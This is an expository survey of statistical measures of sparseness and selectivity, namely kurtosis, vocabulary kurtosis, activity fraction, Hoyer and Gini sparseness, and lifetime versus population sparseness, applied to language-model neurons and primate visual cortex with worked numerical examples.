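Kurtosis has also been used to study a language model's residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. In theory its individual coordinates should have no special meaning, because rotating the stream and adjusting the weights to match leaves the model's output unchanged. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested this by computing the kurtosis across a single token's coordinates (one column of the activation table) and averaging over many tokens.

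If features lie in random directions, the coordinates should look like draws from a Gaussian. In a model with 200 million parameters, their kurtosis was far above the Gaussian value, but fell almost exactly to it after a random rotation. The model therefore had a "privileged basis", a set of coordinates that differ from arbitrary directions. A Gaussian value would not have ruled out a privileged basis, because the features themselves could have Gaussian activations.

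Elhage and colleagues ruled out several causes and came to suspect Adam, a training algorithm that scales the update to each weight separately. In a follow-up, *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, a small model trained with a simpler algorithm showed no privileged basis. Adam may not be the only factor, because in *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026), the mean excess kurtosis of activations was 39.53 in a model with the usual residual path and 0.02 in one without it.

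High kurtosis across coordinates does not mean that any coordinate is selective. Suppose one coordinate is close to 60 for every token while the rest stay near zero. Each token then has very high kurtosis across coordinates, but the constant 60 does not affect that coordinate's own kurtosis across tokens. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) therefore reports kurtosis as a measure of how large the outliers are, and checks separately whether the same few coordinates are large for all tokens. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) points out that earlier researchers had described the privileged basis only by its unusual statistics, without saying what its coordinates do.

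### Kurtosis over the vocabulary

The most developed recent use of kurtosis is vocabulary kurtosis, which is computed from a neuron's output weights rather than its responses. A neuron in a language model adds its output weights, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. At the end of the model, the unembedding matrix converts the stream into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the next-token prediction. Multiplying a neuron's output weights by this matrix shows roughly how much the neuron raises or lowers each token's score. Vocabulary kurtosis is the kurtosis of these values across all tokens.

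This calculation doesn't run any text through the model. A high value means that the neuron's weights favour or suppress a few tokens much more than the rest. It doesn't mean that the neuron responds to few inputs. Gurnee and colleagues used kurtosis together with skewness to sort neurons by their effects. "Prediction" neurons, with high kurtosis and positive skewness, raise the scores of a small set of tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050. "Suppression" neurons, with negative skewness, lower the scores of such a set. Suppression neurons were active far more often when the next token belonged to the set they suppress, which would be hard to guess from the weights.

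Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, proposed high vocabulary kurtosis as a sign that a neuron's weights encode a single concept. They compared neurons that earlier researchers had identified as "concept vectors" with random neurons from the same layers. By vocabulary kurtosis, the median concept vector ranked at the 90th percentile of the random neurons in Llama-2-7B and at the 95th in OLMo-7B. This comparison is partly circular, because concept vectors are known for promoting coherent sets of tokens. Disabling them impairs the model's knowledge of the concepts, which is stronger evidence for their role. In another model, OLMo-2-7B, median vocabulary kurtosis was near zero before training and rose sharply early in training, so it reflects something the model learned.

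Most neurons mix several concepts. Avrahamy and colleagues designed ROTATE to separate them by searching for directions close to a neuron's weight vector that have high vocabulary kurtosis. After finding one, which they call a vocabulary channel, the method excludes the tokens that contributed most and searches again, 50 times per weight vector. They applied it to both input and output weights.

The channels' top tokens mostly differ from the neuron's own. In a sample of 20 neurons from Gemma-2-2B, their median rank in the neuron's original projection was 122,302 out of 256,000, close to the median expected for random tokens. Avrahamy and colleagues take this as a sign that the channels reveal concepts hidden in the original projection. It could also mean that the search finds heavy tails that have little to do with the neuron, so the evidence for the method has to come from tests of the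 neuron's behaviour.

For those tests they sampled 100 neurons from each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. A language model described each channel, then wrote some examples that matched the description and some that didn't. A channel passed if the matching examples activated the neuron significantly more than the others. Depending on the layer, 46% to 71% of channels passed, compared with 33% to 49% of features from sparse autoencoders (networks trained to break activations into sparse parts) and 17% to 25% for a random baseline. Roughly half of the channels in Gemma failed, as did 29% to 42% in Llama.

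The interventions gave clearer results. Removing a channel from a neuron's input weights brought the neuron's activation close to zero on the examples assigned to that channel but left it nearly unchanged on other examples. Removing a channel from the output weights cut the frequency of that channel's tokens by 87% to 90% in text that the model generated from the weights. Removing a different channel raised that frequency by 14% to 24% on average.

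Maximizing kurtosis was not enough to produce these results. FastICA, an older method that also searches for non-Gaussian directions one at a time, did no better than chance on Gemma. ROTATE itself often settled on glitch tokens, which are rare tokens that the model barely trained on and whose vectors have extreme lengths. A few such tokens can dominate the average of the fourth powers, just as one odd image can, so Avrahamy and colleagues had to exclude the known ones in advance.

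Vocabulary kurtosis also does not pick out neurons that act without raising or lowering the scores of particular tokens. Gurnee and colleagues found one in the last layer of GPT-2 medium. Its weights are unusually large, but its direct effects on token scores vary less across tokens than those of any other neuron in the model. Fixing its activation at higher values lowered the model's confidence in its prediction but left the order of the likely tokens mostly unchanged.

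## Activity fraction, Hoyer and Gini sparseness

The four formulas in this section measure responses from zero, whereas excess kurtosis measures them from the unit's mean. They also give less weight to extreme responses, a few of which can determine a unit's kurtosis. Three of the formulas (the activity fraction, a rescaled version of it, and Hoyer sparseness) always rank units in the same order on a fixed stimulus set. Gini sparseness can rank them differently.

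### The activity fraction

For one unit's responses to n stimuli,

activity fraction = (mean response)<sup>2</sup> / (mean squared response).

Rolls and Tovee chose this formula partly because the same quantity appears in the theory of how many memories a network can store. If a unit responds with 1 to a fraction f of the stimuli and 0 to the rest, its mean and mean square response are both f, so its activity fraction is f<sup>2</sup>/f = f. The whole-class unit scores 0.1 because it responds to a tenth of the images.

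Low values mean sparse, which is the opposite of the other measures here, although Rolls and Tovee call the quantity itself "sparseness".

With graded responses, the activity fraction is no longer the fraction of stimuli that a unit responds to. Rolls and Treves (2011), in *The neuronal encoding of information in the brain*, describe the firing rates of cortical neurons as close to an exponential or gamma distribution. An exponential distribution has an activity fraction of 0.5, the same as an on/off unit that responds to half the stimuli, even though a neuron with exponentially distributed rates fires at least a little to nearly all of them.

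The mean squared response equals the squared mean plus the variance, so the activity fraction equals 1/(1 + CV<sup>2</sup>), where CV is the standard deviation divided by the mean. It therefore depends only on the spread of the responses relative to their mean. Adding a positive constant to every response raises the mean without changing the spread, which makes the unit look less sparse.

Vinje and Gallant (2000), in *Sparse Coding and Decorrelation in Primary Visual Cortex During Natural Vision*, turned the activity fraction into a score that rises with sparseness:

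Vinje-Gallant score = (1 − activity fraction) / (1 − 1/n).

The activity fraction has a minimum of 1/n, which it reaches when a unit responds to only one stimulus. The score therefore runs from 0 for a unit that responds equally to all stimuli to 1 for a unit that responds to only one.

Vinje and Gallant recorded 61 neurons in V1 of two macaques during movies that imitated what the eye sees as it scans a photograph, and counted each movie frame as one stimulus. The average sparseness score was 0.41 when the movie covered only the classical receptive field, the region where a stimulus can make the neuron fire by itself, and 0.62 when the movie was four times as wide. The neurons often fired a burst after each simulated eye movement and then adapted, so Vinje and Gallant also averaged the responses within each fixation, which lowered the scores to 0.23 and 0.45. The wider movie still gave a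 higher score, but much of the sparseness had come from the timing of the firing within fixations. Researchers face a similar choice with language models, where a row can have one entry per token or one average per text.

### Hoyer sparseness

Hoyer (2004), in *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints*, used a sparseness measure to control the patterns that non-negative matrix factorization finds. The method approximates a table of non-negative numbers as the product of two smaller ones. On some collections of face photographs it finds parts such as eyes and mouths, and on others it finds patterns that cover the whole face. Hoyer showed that fixing the sparseness of these patterns in advance could produce parts where the ordinary method had not.

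Let A be the sum of the magnitudes of a unit's responses, and E their Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of their squares. Then

Hoyer sparseness = (√n − A/E) / (√n − 1).

If only one response differs from zero, A and E are equal, so A/E is 1 and the score is 1. If all n responses have the same magnitude, A/E is √n and the score is 0. Thom and Palm (2016) note in *Sparse Activity and Sparse Connectivity in Supervised Learning* that A/E always lies between 1 and √n.

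The Vinje-Gallant score depends on the same ratio. When no response is negative, the mean response is A/n and the mean squared response is E<sup>2</sup>/n, so the activity fraction is (A/E)<sup>2</sup>/n. Substituting this into the Vinje-Gallant formula gives

Vinje-Gallant score = (n − (A/E)<sup>2</sup>) / (n − 1).

On a fixed stimulus set, n is constant, and the Hoyer and Vinje-Gallant scores both fall steadily as A/E rises from 1 to √n. The two scores therefore rank any set of units identically, so agreement between them is not independent evidence.

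Their values still differ. For large stimulus sets, the Vinje-Gallant score is close to 1 − (1 − Hoyer)<sup>2</sup>, so a Hoyer sparseness of 0.5 corresponds to a Vinje-Gallant score of about 0.75. Because this relation is curved, the two measures can rank layers differently when averaged over units. Suppose half the units in one layer have a Hoyer sparseness of 0 and the other half 1, while every unit in another layer has 0.45. The mixed layer has the higher average Hoyer sparseness (0.5 against 0.45) but the lower average Vinje-Gallant score (0.5 against about 0.70).

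Both scores measure the angle between a unit's row of responses and a row of equal responses. The cosine of that angle is the square root of the activity fraction. The angle is 88 degrees for the one-image unit, 72 degrees for the whole-class unit and about 2 degrees for the raised-baseline unit.

*A New Family of Poisson Non-negative Matrix Factorization Methods* (2026) uses Hoyer sparseness because rescaling does not affect it, but remarks that it arguably measures skewness rather than sparsity. For non-negative responses, it does not quite measure skewness. An exponential distribution and an on/off unit active on half the stimuli have the same Hoyer sparseness, but their skewness is 2 and 0 respectively. The remark is fair in that Hoyer sparseness does not count zeros, since the exponential distribution has essentially none and the on/off unit is zero for half the stimuli.

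### Gini sparseness and the Lorenz curve

Economists use the Gini index to measure inequality of income or wealth. Gini sparseness applies the same index to a unit's responses across images. It is based on the Lorenz curve, which plots the cumulative share of the unit's total response against the cumulative share of images, ordered from the weakest response to the strongest. If all responses are equal, the curve is a straight diagonal. The more unequal they are, the further the curve falls below the diagonal. Gini sparseness is twice the area between the curve and the diagonal.

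With the responses sorted so that r<sub>1</sub> is the smallest and r<sub>n</sub> the largest, Hurley and Rickard give the formula

Gini sparseness = 1 − 2 Σ (r<sub>k</sub>/A) × (n − k + ½)/n,

where the sum runs over k from 1 to n. The weakest response has the largest weight and the strongest has the smallest, so the weights depend on rank and not on size.

An equivalent formula may be easier to picture. Sheng, Zhang and Diao (2025), in *Toward Unifying Group Fairness Evaluation from a Sparsity Perspective*, write the index as the average absolute difference between all pairs of values, divided by twice their mean. (The average includes each value paired with itself.)

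The Lorenz curve of the whole-class unit stays at zero for the first 90% of the images and then rises in a straight line to 100%. The area under it is 0.05 and the area under the diagonal is 0.5. The Gini sparseness is twice the difference, or 0.90. In general, an on/off unit that responds to a fraction f of the images has a Gini sparseness of 1 − f. The highest possible value for n images is therefore 1 − 1/n, which occurs when the unit responds to only one image.

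Researchers also use the Gini index to track sparseness during training. Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2025), in *Simplicial Embeddings Improve Sample Efficiency in Actor–Critic Agents*, added a layer to networks that control simulated robots. The layer divides its values into groups and makes the values in each group positive and sum to 1. The layer's Gini sparseness rose during training, as they expected, because one value in a group can increase only if others decrease.

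### Scores of the five test units

| Unit | Activity fraction | Vinje-Gallant | Hoyer | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-image | 0.001 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Whole-class | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Two-class | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| Partial-class | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Raised-baseline | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.01 |

These measures all rank the units in the same order, with the one-image unit first and the raised-baseline unit last. Kurtosis also ranks the one-image unit first, but it ties the raised-baseline unit with the whole-class unit.

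Gini and Hoyer rank the units in the same order, but the columns are not interchangeable. With a threshold of 0.8, the whole-class unit would count as sparse by Gini but not by Hoyer.

A single outlier changes these scores much less than it changes kurtosis. The stray response of 10 that raised the two-class unit's excess kurtosis to about 138 would raise its Hoyer sparseness from 0.57 to 0.64 and its Gini sparseness only from 0.80 to 0.81.

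### When Gini and Hoyer disagree

Two units tested on ten images are enough to show that the measures can disagree. The first unit responds with 0 to five images and 1 to the other five. The second responds with 1 to nine images and 8 to the tenth.

| Responses | Gini | Hoyer |
|---|---|---|
| Five 0s, five 1s | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Nine 1s, one 8 | 0.37 | 0.54 |

The on/off unit has the higher Gini sparseness, but the unit with one response of 8 and nine responses of 1 has the higher Hoyer sparseness. Hoyer depends on squared responses, and the 8 contributes 64 of the second unit's total of 73. Gini weights responses by rank, so the 8 gets the smallest weight and the nine equal responses get larger ones.

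Gini and Hoyer can disagree about which of two units is more unequal only when the units' Lorenz curves cross. The weakest half of the responses contributes nothing to the total for the on/off unit and 29% for the other unit, but the weakest nine responses contribute 80% for the on/off unit and 53% for the other. The curves cross at about 71% of the images, so each unit is more unequal in one part of its range. When one curve lies below the other throughout, moving response from stronger images to weaker ones can turn the more unequal unit's responses into the other's, apart from scale. Every such move lowers both Gini and Hoyer, so the two measures must agree.

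The curves of the five test units never cross, so the measures all ranked the units in the same order. The two-class and partial-class curves come close, however, reaching 70% and 71% of the total at 94% of the images. If the partial-class unit's 300 weaker responses were 0.15 instead of 0.5, its Hoyer sparseness would be 0.61, above the two-class unit's 0.57, but its Gini sparseness would be 0.79, just below the two-class unit's 0.80.

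Both orders are valid. Hoyer is better when a few strong responses matter most, and Gini is better when it matters whether a unit is quiet for the rest of the images.

### Six criteria for a sparseness measure

Hurley and Rickard tried to choose between measures by stating how a good one should behave. They took four criteria from economics, where Dalton had used versions of them in 1920 to judge measures of inequality, and added two more recent ones. Most of the names come from thinking of each response as a person's wealth:

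- **Robin Hood:** moving some response from a stronger image to a weaker one, without reversing their order, must lower the score.
- **Scaling:** multiplying every response by the same positive number must not change it.
- **Rising Tide:** adding the same positive amount to every response must lower it, unless all responses were already equal.
- **Cloning:** repeating the whole row must not change it.
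- **Bill Gates:** once a response is large enough, increasing it further must raise the score.
- **Babies:** adding a response of zero must raise it.

They compared fifteen measures on small test vectors. The table applies three of the measures to those vectors. The uncentred kurtosis is the sum of fourth powers divided by the square of the sum of squares, without subtracting the mean.

| Criterion | Change | Required | Gini | Hoyer | Uncentred kurtosis |
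|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood | [0, 1, 3, 5] to [0, 2, 3, 4] | fall | 0.47 to 0.36 | 0.48 to 0.33 | 0.58 to 0.42 |
| Scaling | [0, 1, 3, 5] to [0, 2, 6, 10] | no change | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Rising Tide | [1, 3, 5] to [1.5, 3.5, 5.5] | fall | 0.30 to 0.25 | 0.29 to 0.22 | 0.58 to 0.53 |
| Cloning | [0, 1, 3, 5] to [0, 0, 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5] | no change | 0.47 | 0.48 to 0.37 | 0.58 to 0.29 |
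| Bill Gates | [0, 1, 3, 5] to [0, 1, 3, 20] | rise | 0.47 to 0.65 | 0.48 to 0.81 | 0.58 to 0.95 |
| Babies | [0, 1, 3, 5] to [0, 0, 0, 1, 3, 5] | rise | 0.47 to 0.65 | 0.48 to 0.64 | 0.58, no change |

Gini was the only one of the fifteen measures to meet all six criteria. Hoyer failed only cloning. The uncentred kurtosis failed cloning, Babies and Robin Hood. It passes the Robin Hood example in the table, but changing [0.3, 1, 2] to [0.31, 0.99, 2] raises the kurtosis from 0.656 to 0.659 when it should fall.

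Two of those three failures, cloning and Babies, occur because Hurley and Rickard's formula uses sums where kurtosis normally uses averages. Using averages multiplies the score by n, which makes it satisfy both criteria, but it still fails Robin Hood. Excess kurtosis also fails Rising Tide, because adding the same constant to every value leaves it unchanged.

The original paper contains some errors. Its list of examples reverses the Rising Tide inequality, contradicting the definition earlier in the paper, and omits a 3 and a 5 from the cloned vector. The results also list E/A as failing Rising Tide and Hoyer as satisfying it. Both cannot be true, because with n fixed, Hoyer rises exactly when E/A rises. For [1, 3, 5], E/A falls from 0.66 to 0.64, as the criterion requires.

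Hurley and Rickard prove that any measure that meets Robin Hood and Scaling also meets Bill Gates, and that it meets Babies too if it meets Cloning. The second proof starts with n + 1 copies of a row of n responses. Emptying one copy into the others in proportion to their values reverses Robin Hood and so raises the score. Rescaling then gives n copies of the original row and n zeros, which is the same as n clones of the row with one zero added.

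Hoyer's failure has a simple cause. Diao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Pruning Deep Neural Networks from a Sparsity Perspective*, use the PQ index, which compares two ways of measuring a vector's length, set by the numbers p and q. With p = 1 and q = 2, it equals

1 − (A/E)/√n,

or 1 minus the square root of the activity fraction. This is Hoyer sparseness without the final adjustment that makes the maximum exactly 1. Diao and colleagues prove that the PQ index meets all six criteria, and credit Hurley and Rickard with an earlier proof for a similar form. The same holds for 1 minus the activity fraction, so Vinje and Gallant's rescaling also costs them the cloning property.

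The PQ index ranks units exactly as Hoyer does on a fixed stimulus set, so it ranks the two ten-image units differently from Gini, even though the PQ index and Gini both meet every criterion. The criteria therefore do not settle the choice between Gini and Hoyer. *A Generalised Differential Framework for Measuring Signal Sparsity* (2016) constructs a family of measures that meet the criteria, including Gini.

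Neither measure bounds the other in general. Sheng and colleagues state as a theorem that the PQ index with p = 1 and q = 2 never exceeds Gini. This is true for on/off units, but it fails for a row with 999 responses of 1 and one of 32, which has a PQ index of 0.28 and a Gini sparseness of 0.03.

### Do the criteria suit units?

Scaling clearly does. The next layer can multiply a unit's output by any weight, so the units of measurement have no special meaning.

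Cloning matters when researchers compare scores from test sets of different sizes. Thom and Palm argue that a sparseness measure does not need this property, noting that connections in the human brain are about 170 times sparser than in a rat's. Their example is weak evidence about showing a unit the same images twice, because a human brain is not many copies of a rat's brain. In practice, the error is small for large test sets. With ten equal classes, the whole-class unit's Hoyer sparseness is 0.76 for 100 images, 0.71 for 1,000 and 0.69 for 50,000.

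Adding 90 classes to which the whole-class unit does not respond has a larger effect, raising its Gini sparseness from 0.90 to 0.99 and its Hoyer sparseness from 0.71 to 0.91. The unit has not changed, but it now responds to a smaller share of the images, and sparseness is supposed to measure how small that share is.

The Robin Hood property is reasonable for sparseness but can be wrong for selectivity. Suppose the partial-class unit responded with 0.6 to all 100 images of class A, instead of with 1 to 60 of them. It would then be a localist unit, since its responses outside the class never exceed 0.5. But this change only moves response from images that had more of it to images that had less, so Gini falls from 0.68 to 0.61 and Hoyer from 0.44 to 0.38.

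Rising Tide is the most doubtful criterion for units. It requires that adding a constant to all of a unit's activations lower its sparseness score. Adding 0.9 to a scaled-down version of the whole-class unit, for example, lowers its Gini sparseness from 0.90 to 0.01. The criterion makes sense for wealth, because giving everyone an extra trillion dollars would leave them about equally rich. For a unit, the baseline should count if a researcher wants to know how much total activity the unit produces, or how a memory network without adjustable biases would perform. If the question is what the next layer can learn from the unit, a baseline that the next layer can cancel should not matter.

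In Rolls and Tovee's brain recordings, correcting for spontaneous firing lowered the mean activity fraction from 0.65 to 0.33, but the size of the drop varied between cells. The fraction fell from 0.58 to 0.49 for a neuron with a spontaneous rate of 20 spikes per second, and from 0.49 to 0.31 for one with a rate of 3.7.

The correction can also make neurons look sparse when there is little response to measure. The neurons' average activity fraction fell from 0.82 to 0.60 for faces and from 0.80 to 0.35 for other pictures, so they looked sparser for the non-face pictures, about which their firing carried almost no information. The neuron with the high spontaneous rate fired on average 3 spikes per second below that rate for non-faces. Setting negative values to zero removed most of those responses and left a few positive ones, which lowered its activity fraction for non-faces from 0.81 to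 0.21. Some of the remaining responses may have been real, since a few of the non-face pictures contained small figures of people. But the activity fraction ignores scale, so it cannot distinguish a few strong responses from a few weak fluctuations.

When some stimuli push a neuron below its spontaneous rate, Rolls and Tovee suggest measuring its responses from its lowest rate. This keeps the decreases, but makes every value depend on the one stimulus with the lowest response. If the whole-class unit responded with −1 to one image outside its class, subtracting the minimum would add 1 to all its other responses and reduce its Gini sparseness from 0.90 to 0.08.

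A decrease in a neuron's response can be as informative as an increase. Karantzas and colleagues measured sparseness by skewness and found that neurons with higher baseline rates tended to be less sparse. Skewness ignores a constant baseline, so the formula did not cause this result. These neurons' responses varied both above and below the baseline, whereas a neuron with a baseline near zero has little room to decrease. The researchers used their models to find the images that would excite each of the less sparse neurons most and least, and found that the most exciting images shared one distinct feature and the least exciting shared another.

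A network unit can work in a similar way. For example, a unit that responds with 0 to class A and 1 to everything else identifies class A perfectly. Its excess kurtosis is 5.1, the same as the whole-class unit's, but its Gini sparseness is 0.10 and its Hoyer sparseness is 0.05, because under both measures a response of 0 counts as the absence of a signal.

### Negative responses

The Hoyer and Gini formulas use magnitudes, so negative responses lose their signs. Rolls and Tovee's activity fraction does not take magnitudes, because firing rates are never negative. With signed activations, positive and negative responses cancel in its mean.

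Using signed responses or their absolute values can give opposite results for the same unit. Suppose a unit responds with +1 to half the images and −1 to the other half. Its mean response is 0, so its activity fraction is 0, which would make it as sparse as possible. With absolute values, all its responses are equal, so it is as dense as possible by every measure. Hoyer states explicitly that the score is zero when all components are equal "up to signs".

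Small negative values also matter, because there may be many of them. Suppose a unit with a GELU non-linearity responds with 1 to each of the 100 images in class A and with −0.1 to each of the other 900.

| Treatment of the negative responses | Vinje-Gallant | Hoyer | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the signs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 9.9 |
| Take absolute values | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Set negatives to zero | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
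| Subtract the minimum | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.90 |

Keeping the signs makes all three scores exceed their intended maximum, though the excess is visible only in Gini. Taking absolute values keeps the scores in range, but it treats −0.1 as a weak positive response to the other classes and cuts Gini by more than half. Setting negatives to zero works for this unit, but it would erase the signal from a unit that marks a class with a strongly negative value.

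Splitting the row into two avoids both problems. One row keeps the positive responses and replaces the rest with zeros, and the other does the same with the magnitudes of the negative responses. Hoyer split the contrast of photographs into positive and negative channels in this way, much as the retina does. For a unit that responds with +1 to class A, −1 to class B and 0 to everything else, taking absolute values gives a Gini sparseness of 0.80, the same as for the two-class unit. The separate rows score 0.90 each and show that the unit distinguishes A from B. A row that contains only zeros has no score, because every formula in this section would divide zero by zero.

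## Lifetime sparseness and population sparseness

The same formulas measure lifetime sparseness along a row of the activation table and population sparseness down a column. *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis*, for example, uses the Vinje-Gallant score for both, summing over stimuli for lifetime sparseness and over units for population sparseness. Researchers then usually average the scores into one number for the whole population.

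Electrodes record few cells at a time, so neuroscientists mostly measured lifetime sparseness and used it as a stand-in for population sparseness. Lehky and colleagues say that Rolls and Tovee, among others, implicitly treated the two as interchangeable. Three tables, each with four units and four stimuli, are enough to show that the two measures are not interchangeable.

### Three small tables

In the first table, every unit responds only to stimulus 1.

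| | Stimulus 1 | Stimulus 2 | Stimulus 3 | Stimulus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unit 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unit 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unit 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each row contains only one nonzero response, so every unit has a lifetime sparseness of 1, the highest possible Vinje-Gallant score. Stimulus 1 activates all the units equally, so its population sparseness is 0. The other three stimuli activate no units, so their population sparseness is undefined.

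In the second table, unit 1 responds to everything and the other units are dead.

| | Stimulus 1 | Stimulus 2 | Stimulus 3 | Stimulus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unit 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unit 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unit 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Now every column has a population sparseness of 1, while the only unit with a score has a lifetime sparseness of 0.

In the third table, each unit responds to a different stimulus, and both scores are 1 throughout.

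| | Stimulus 1 | Stimulus 2 | Stimulus 3 | Stimulus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unit 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Unit 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Unit 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the four stimuli are equally likely, identifying one takes 2 bits. The diagonal table provides both bits, and the first table provides 0.81 bits. The second table provides none because every stimulus produces the same column, even though its population sparseness is perfect.

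Current papers differ in how they handle empty rows and columns, and this choice can determine the result. In the first table, average population sparseness is 0 if the researcher skips the empty columns and 0.75 if each counts as 1. Replacing the zeros with 0.01 would make every column perfectly even, so the average would be 0 without any special rule.

### When the two averages must agree

Each of the three tables has 1s in four of its sixteen cells. The average unit therefore responds to 25% of the stimuli, and the average stimulus activates 25% of the units. Both percentages are the number of 1s divided by the number of cells, so they are equal in any on/off table, and a reported match between them is not evidence about the neurons.

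Gini sparseness shares this property when responses are on or off, because a row or column with a fraction f of active cells scores 1 − f. Both Gini averages then equal 1 minus the density of the table, provided no row or column is empty. Hoyer sparseness depends on the square root of f, so its averages can differ even in a table without empty rows. If unit 1 in the diagonal table responded to all four stimuli, both Gini averages would be 0.56, but the average Hoyer sparseness would be 0.75 along the rows and 0.69 down the columns. With graded responses, the Gini averages can differ too.

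Lehky and colleagues give another condition, writing that lifetime and population sparseness would necessarily be equal if all neurons had identical response distributions. The first table is a counterexample, because its four rows are identical and its two scores are as far apart as possible. The units must also respond independently of each other. Lehky and colleagues simulated neurons that shared one distribution, and the two measures came within 2% of each other.

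### Image filters that are sparse in only one direction

Willmore and Tolhurst (2001) compared lifetime and population sparseness in several biologically inspired schemes for coding natural images. They measured population sparseness by kurtosis, the activity fraction and the share of active units, and the three measures agreed closely. Lifetime kurtosis, however, was uncorrelated with population sparseness across the codes, so the choice between measuring across stimuli or across units mattered more than the choice of formula.

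One group of codes used Gabor-like filters, which look like small patches of stripes and resemble the receptive fields of many V1 neurons. These codes had high lifetime kurtosis but rather low population sparseness. Researchers had often assumed from the high kurtosis that population sparseness was high too. A plausible reason for the difference is that most images lack the edge that a given filter matches, but almost any photograph contains enough edges to activate many filters.

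Principal components gave the highest population sparseness. These filters are ordered so that the first captures as much of the variation between images as possible, the second as much as possible of the rest, and so on. Photographs differ far more in their broad patterns of light and dark than in fine detail, so the first few components give large positive or negative values for nearly every image, while hundreds of later ones give small values. Each column is very uneven, as in the second table, because the same few filters give the large values every time.

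### Neurons in the inferotemporal cortex

Lehky and colleagues recorded the responses of 674 neurons to 806 photographs and found that population sparseness was much higher than lifetime sparseness. Mean excess kurtosis was 12.51 for single photographs across neurons (population sparseness) and 3.50 for single neurons across photographs (lifetime sparseness). The medians were 9.61 and 1.88.

A population can look sparse just because some neurons fire more than others whatever the stimulus. In an example from the same paper, 99 neurons fire at 10 spikes per second to every stimulus and one neuron fires at 100. Excess kurtosis across this population is 95 for every stimulus, although no neuron's firing rate changes with the stimulus.

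To control for such differences, Lehky and colleagues divided each neuron's responses by its mean response, which cannot change the neuron's own kurtosis. The median population kurtosis fell only to 7.98, still more than four times the single-neuron figure. On the Vinje-Gallant score, however, the division removed about three quarters of the gap between the population and single neurons. The population median fell from 0.56 to 0.36, compared with 0.29 for single neurons.

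Most of the remaining kurtosis came from differences between neurons in dynamic range, meaning how much each neuron's firing varied between photographs. When the researchers divided each neuron's responses by their standard deviation instead of their mean, population kurtosis dropped below single-neuron kurtosis. Most of the neurons that made the population look sparse were not narrowly tuned. Removing the 10% of neurons with the highest lifetime kurtosis had little effect on population sparseness, but removing the 10% with the widest dynamic range lowered it sharply.

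A spread of dynamic ranges produces heavy tails in the population responses by itself, as it did in Lehky and colleagues' own model, which contained no features. This weakens their conclusion that the heavy tails are a sign that different neurons detect a vast number of different features. Dong and colleagues later simulated 10,000 neurons that each responded to a small random selection of 2,000 stimuli. Population sparseness was higher than lifetime sparseness in most cases, which they take as support for the conclusion about features. However, some of their simulated neurons responded up to 50 times as strongly as others, so the spread of dynamic ranges could also explain the result.

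Franco and colleagues (2007) had reported, from 44 neurons and 20 images, that the two kinds of sparseness were equal in this part of the brain. Lehky and colleagues attribute the disagreement to sample size. In their data, both kinds of kurtosis grew as they included more neurons or images, and population kurtosis grew faster, so a small sample hides the difference.

### Pseudosparseness

Lehky, Tanaka and Sereno (2021), in *Pseudosparse neural coding in the visual system of primates*, call a population pseudosparse if its responses to each stimulus are very uneven but the same neurons are always the most active, as with the neuron that always fires at 100.

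Two model populations of 100 neurons illustrate the difference between lifetime and population sparseness. In one, every stimulus produces a new random set of responses from a fixed skewed distribution. In the other, every stimulus produces the same set, so each neuron's response never changes. The excess kurtosis across neurons is 1.705 in both populations, and any other formula applied to the responses to one stimulus at a time would also fail to distinguish them.

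Their pseudosparseness index is the mean correlation between all pairs of columns, where each column holds the population's responses to one stimulus. It is 0 for the first model population and 1 for the second. The researchers calculated it for 15 macaque data sets covering seven areas of the cortex, and the values ranged from 0.59 to 0.98. Both extremes came from the lateral intraparietal cortex, an area involved in attention and eye movements, where the index was 0.98 for eight shapes and 0.59 for eight locations. In the inferotemporal cortex, it was higher for locations than for shapes. The index therefore depends on the stimuli as well as the neurons.

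In V1 the pattern hardly depended on the stimuli. The experimenters recorded the same 66 neurons' responses to striped gratings and natural images, and each neuron's average response to one set almost perfectly predicted its average response to the other (a correlation of 0.99). Lehky and colleagues suggest that each neuron has a fairly fixed baseline rate. In their model, the spread of baselines across neurons affected the index more than any other property of the neurons' responses. Removing it lowered the index from 0.74 to 0.33, while changing the average baseline made little difference. The index also rose when the stimuli covered only part of the range of features to which the neurons were tuned, because neurons tuned to the rest of the range stayed quiet for every stimulus.

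Population size had a large effect on kurtosis but not on the index. With 66 V1 neurons, excess kurtosis was 2.24 for gratings and 3.04 for natural images. With ten neurons from ten recording sessions, it was −0.72 and −0.59, below the Gaussian value of 0. Random groups of ten from the larger population gave similar results, so the drop came from the number of neurons, not the recording method. A group of ten will usually miss the rare, very active neurons. The index was about 0.78 for the 66 neurons and 0.72 for the groups of ten.

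Lehky and colleagues argue that highly correlated responses carry less information, and none if the correlation is perfect. This is true of their model population, whose response never changes. In general, though, the index is a poor guide to information. Suppose the four units of the diagonal table had baselines of 0, 10, 20 and 30. Every pair of columns would then have a correlation above 0.99, but each stimulus would still produce a different column, and subtracting the baselines would recover the diagonal table. In the brain, random variation in firing could hide such small differences, but the next layer of an artificial network could use them easily.

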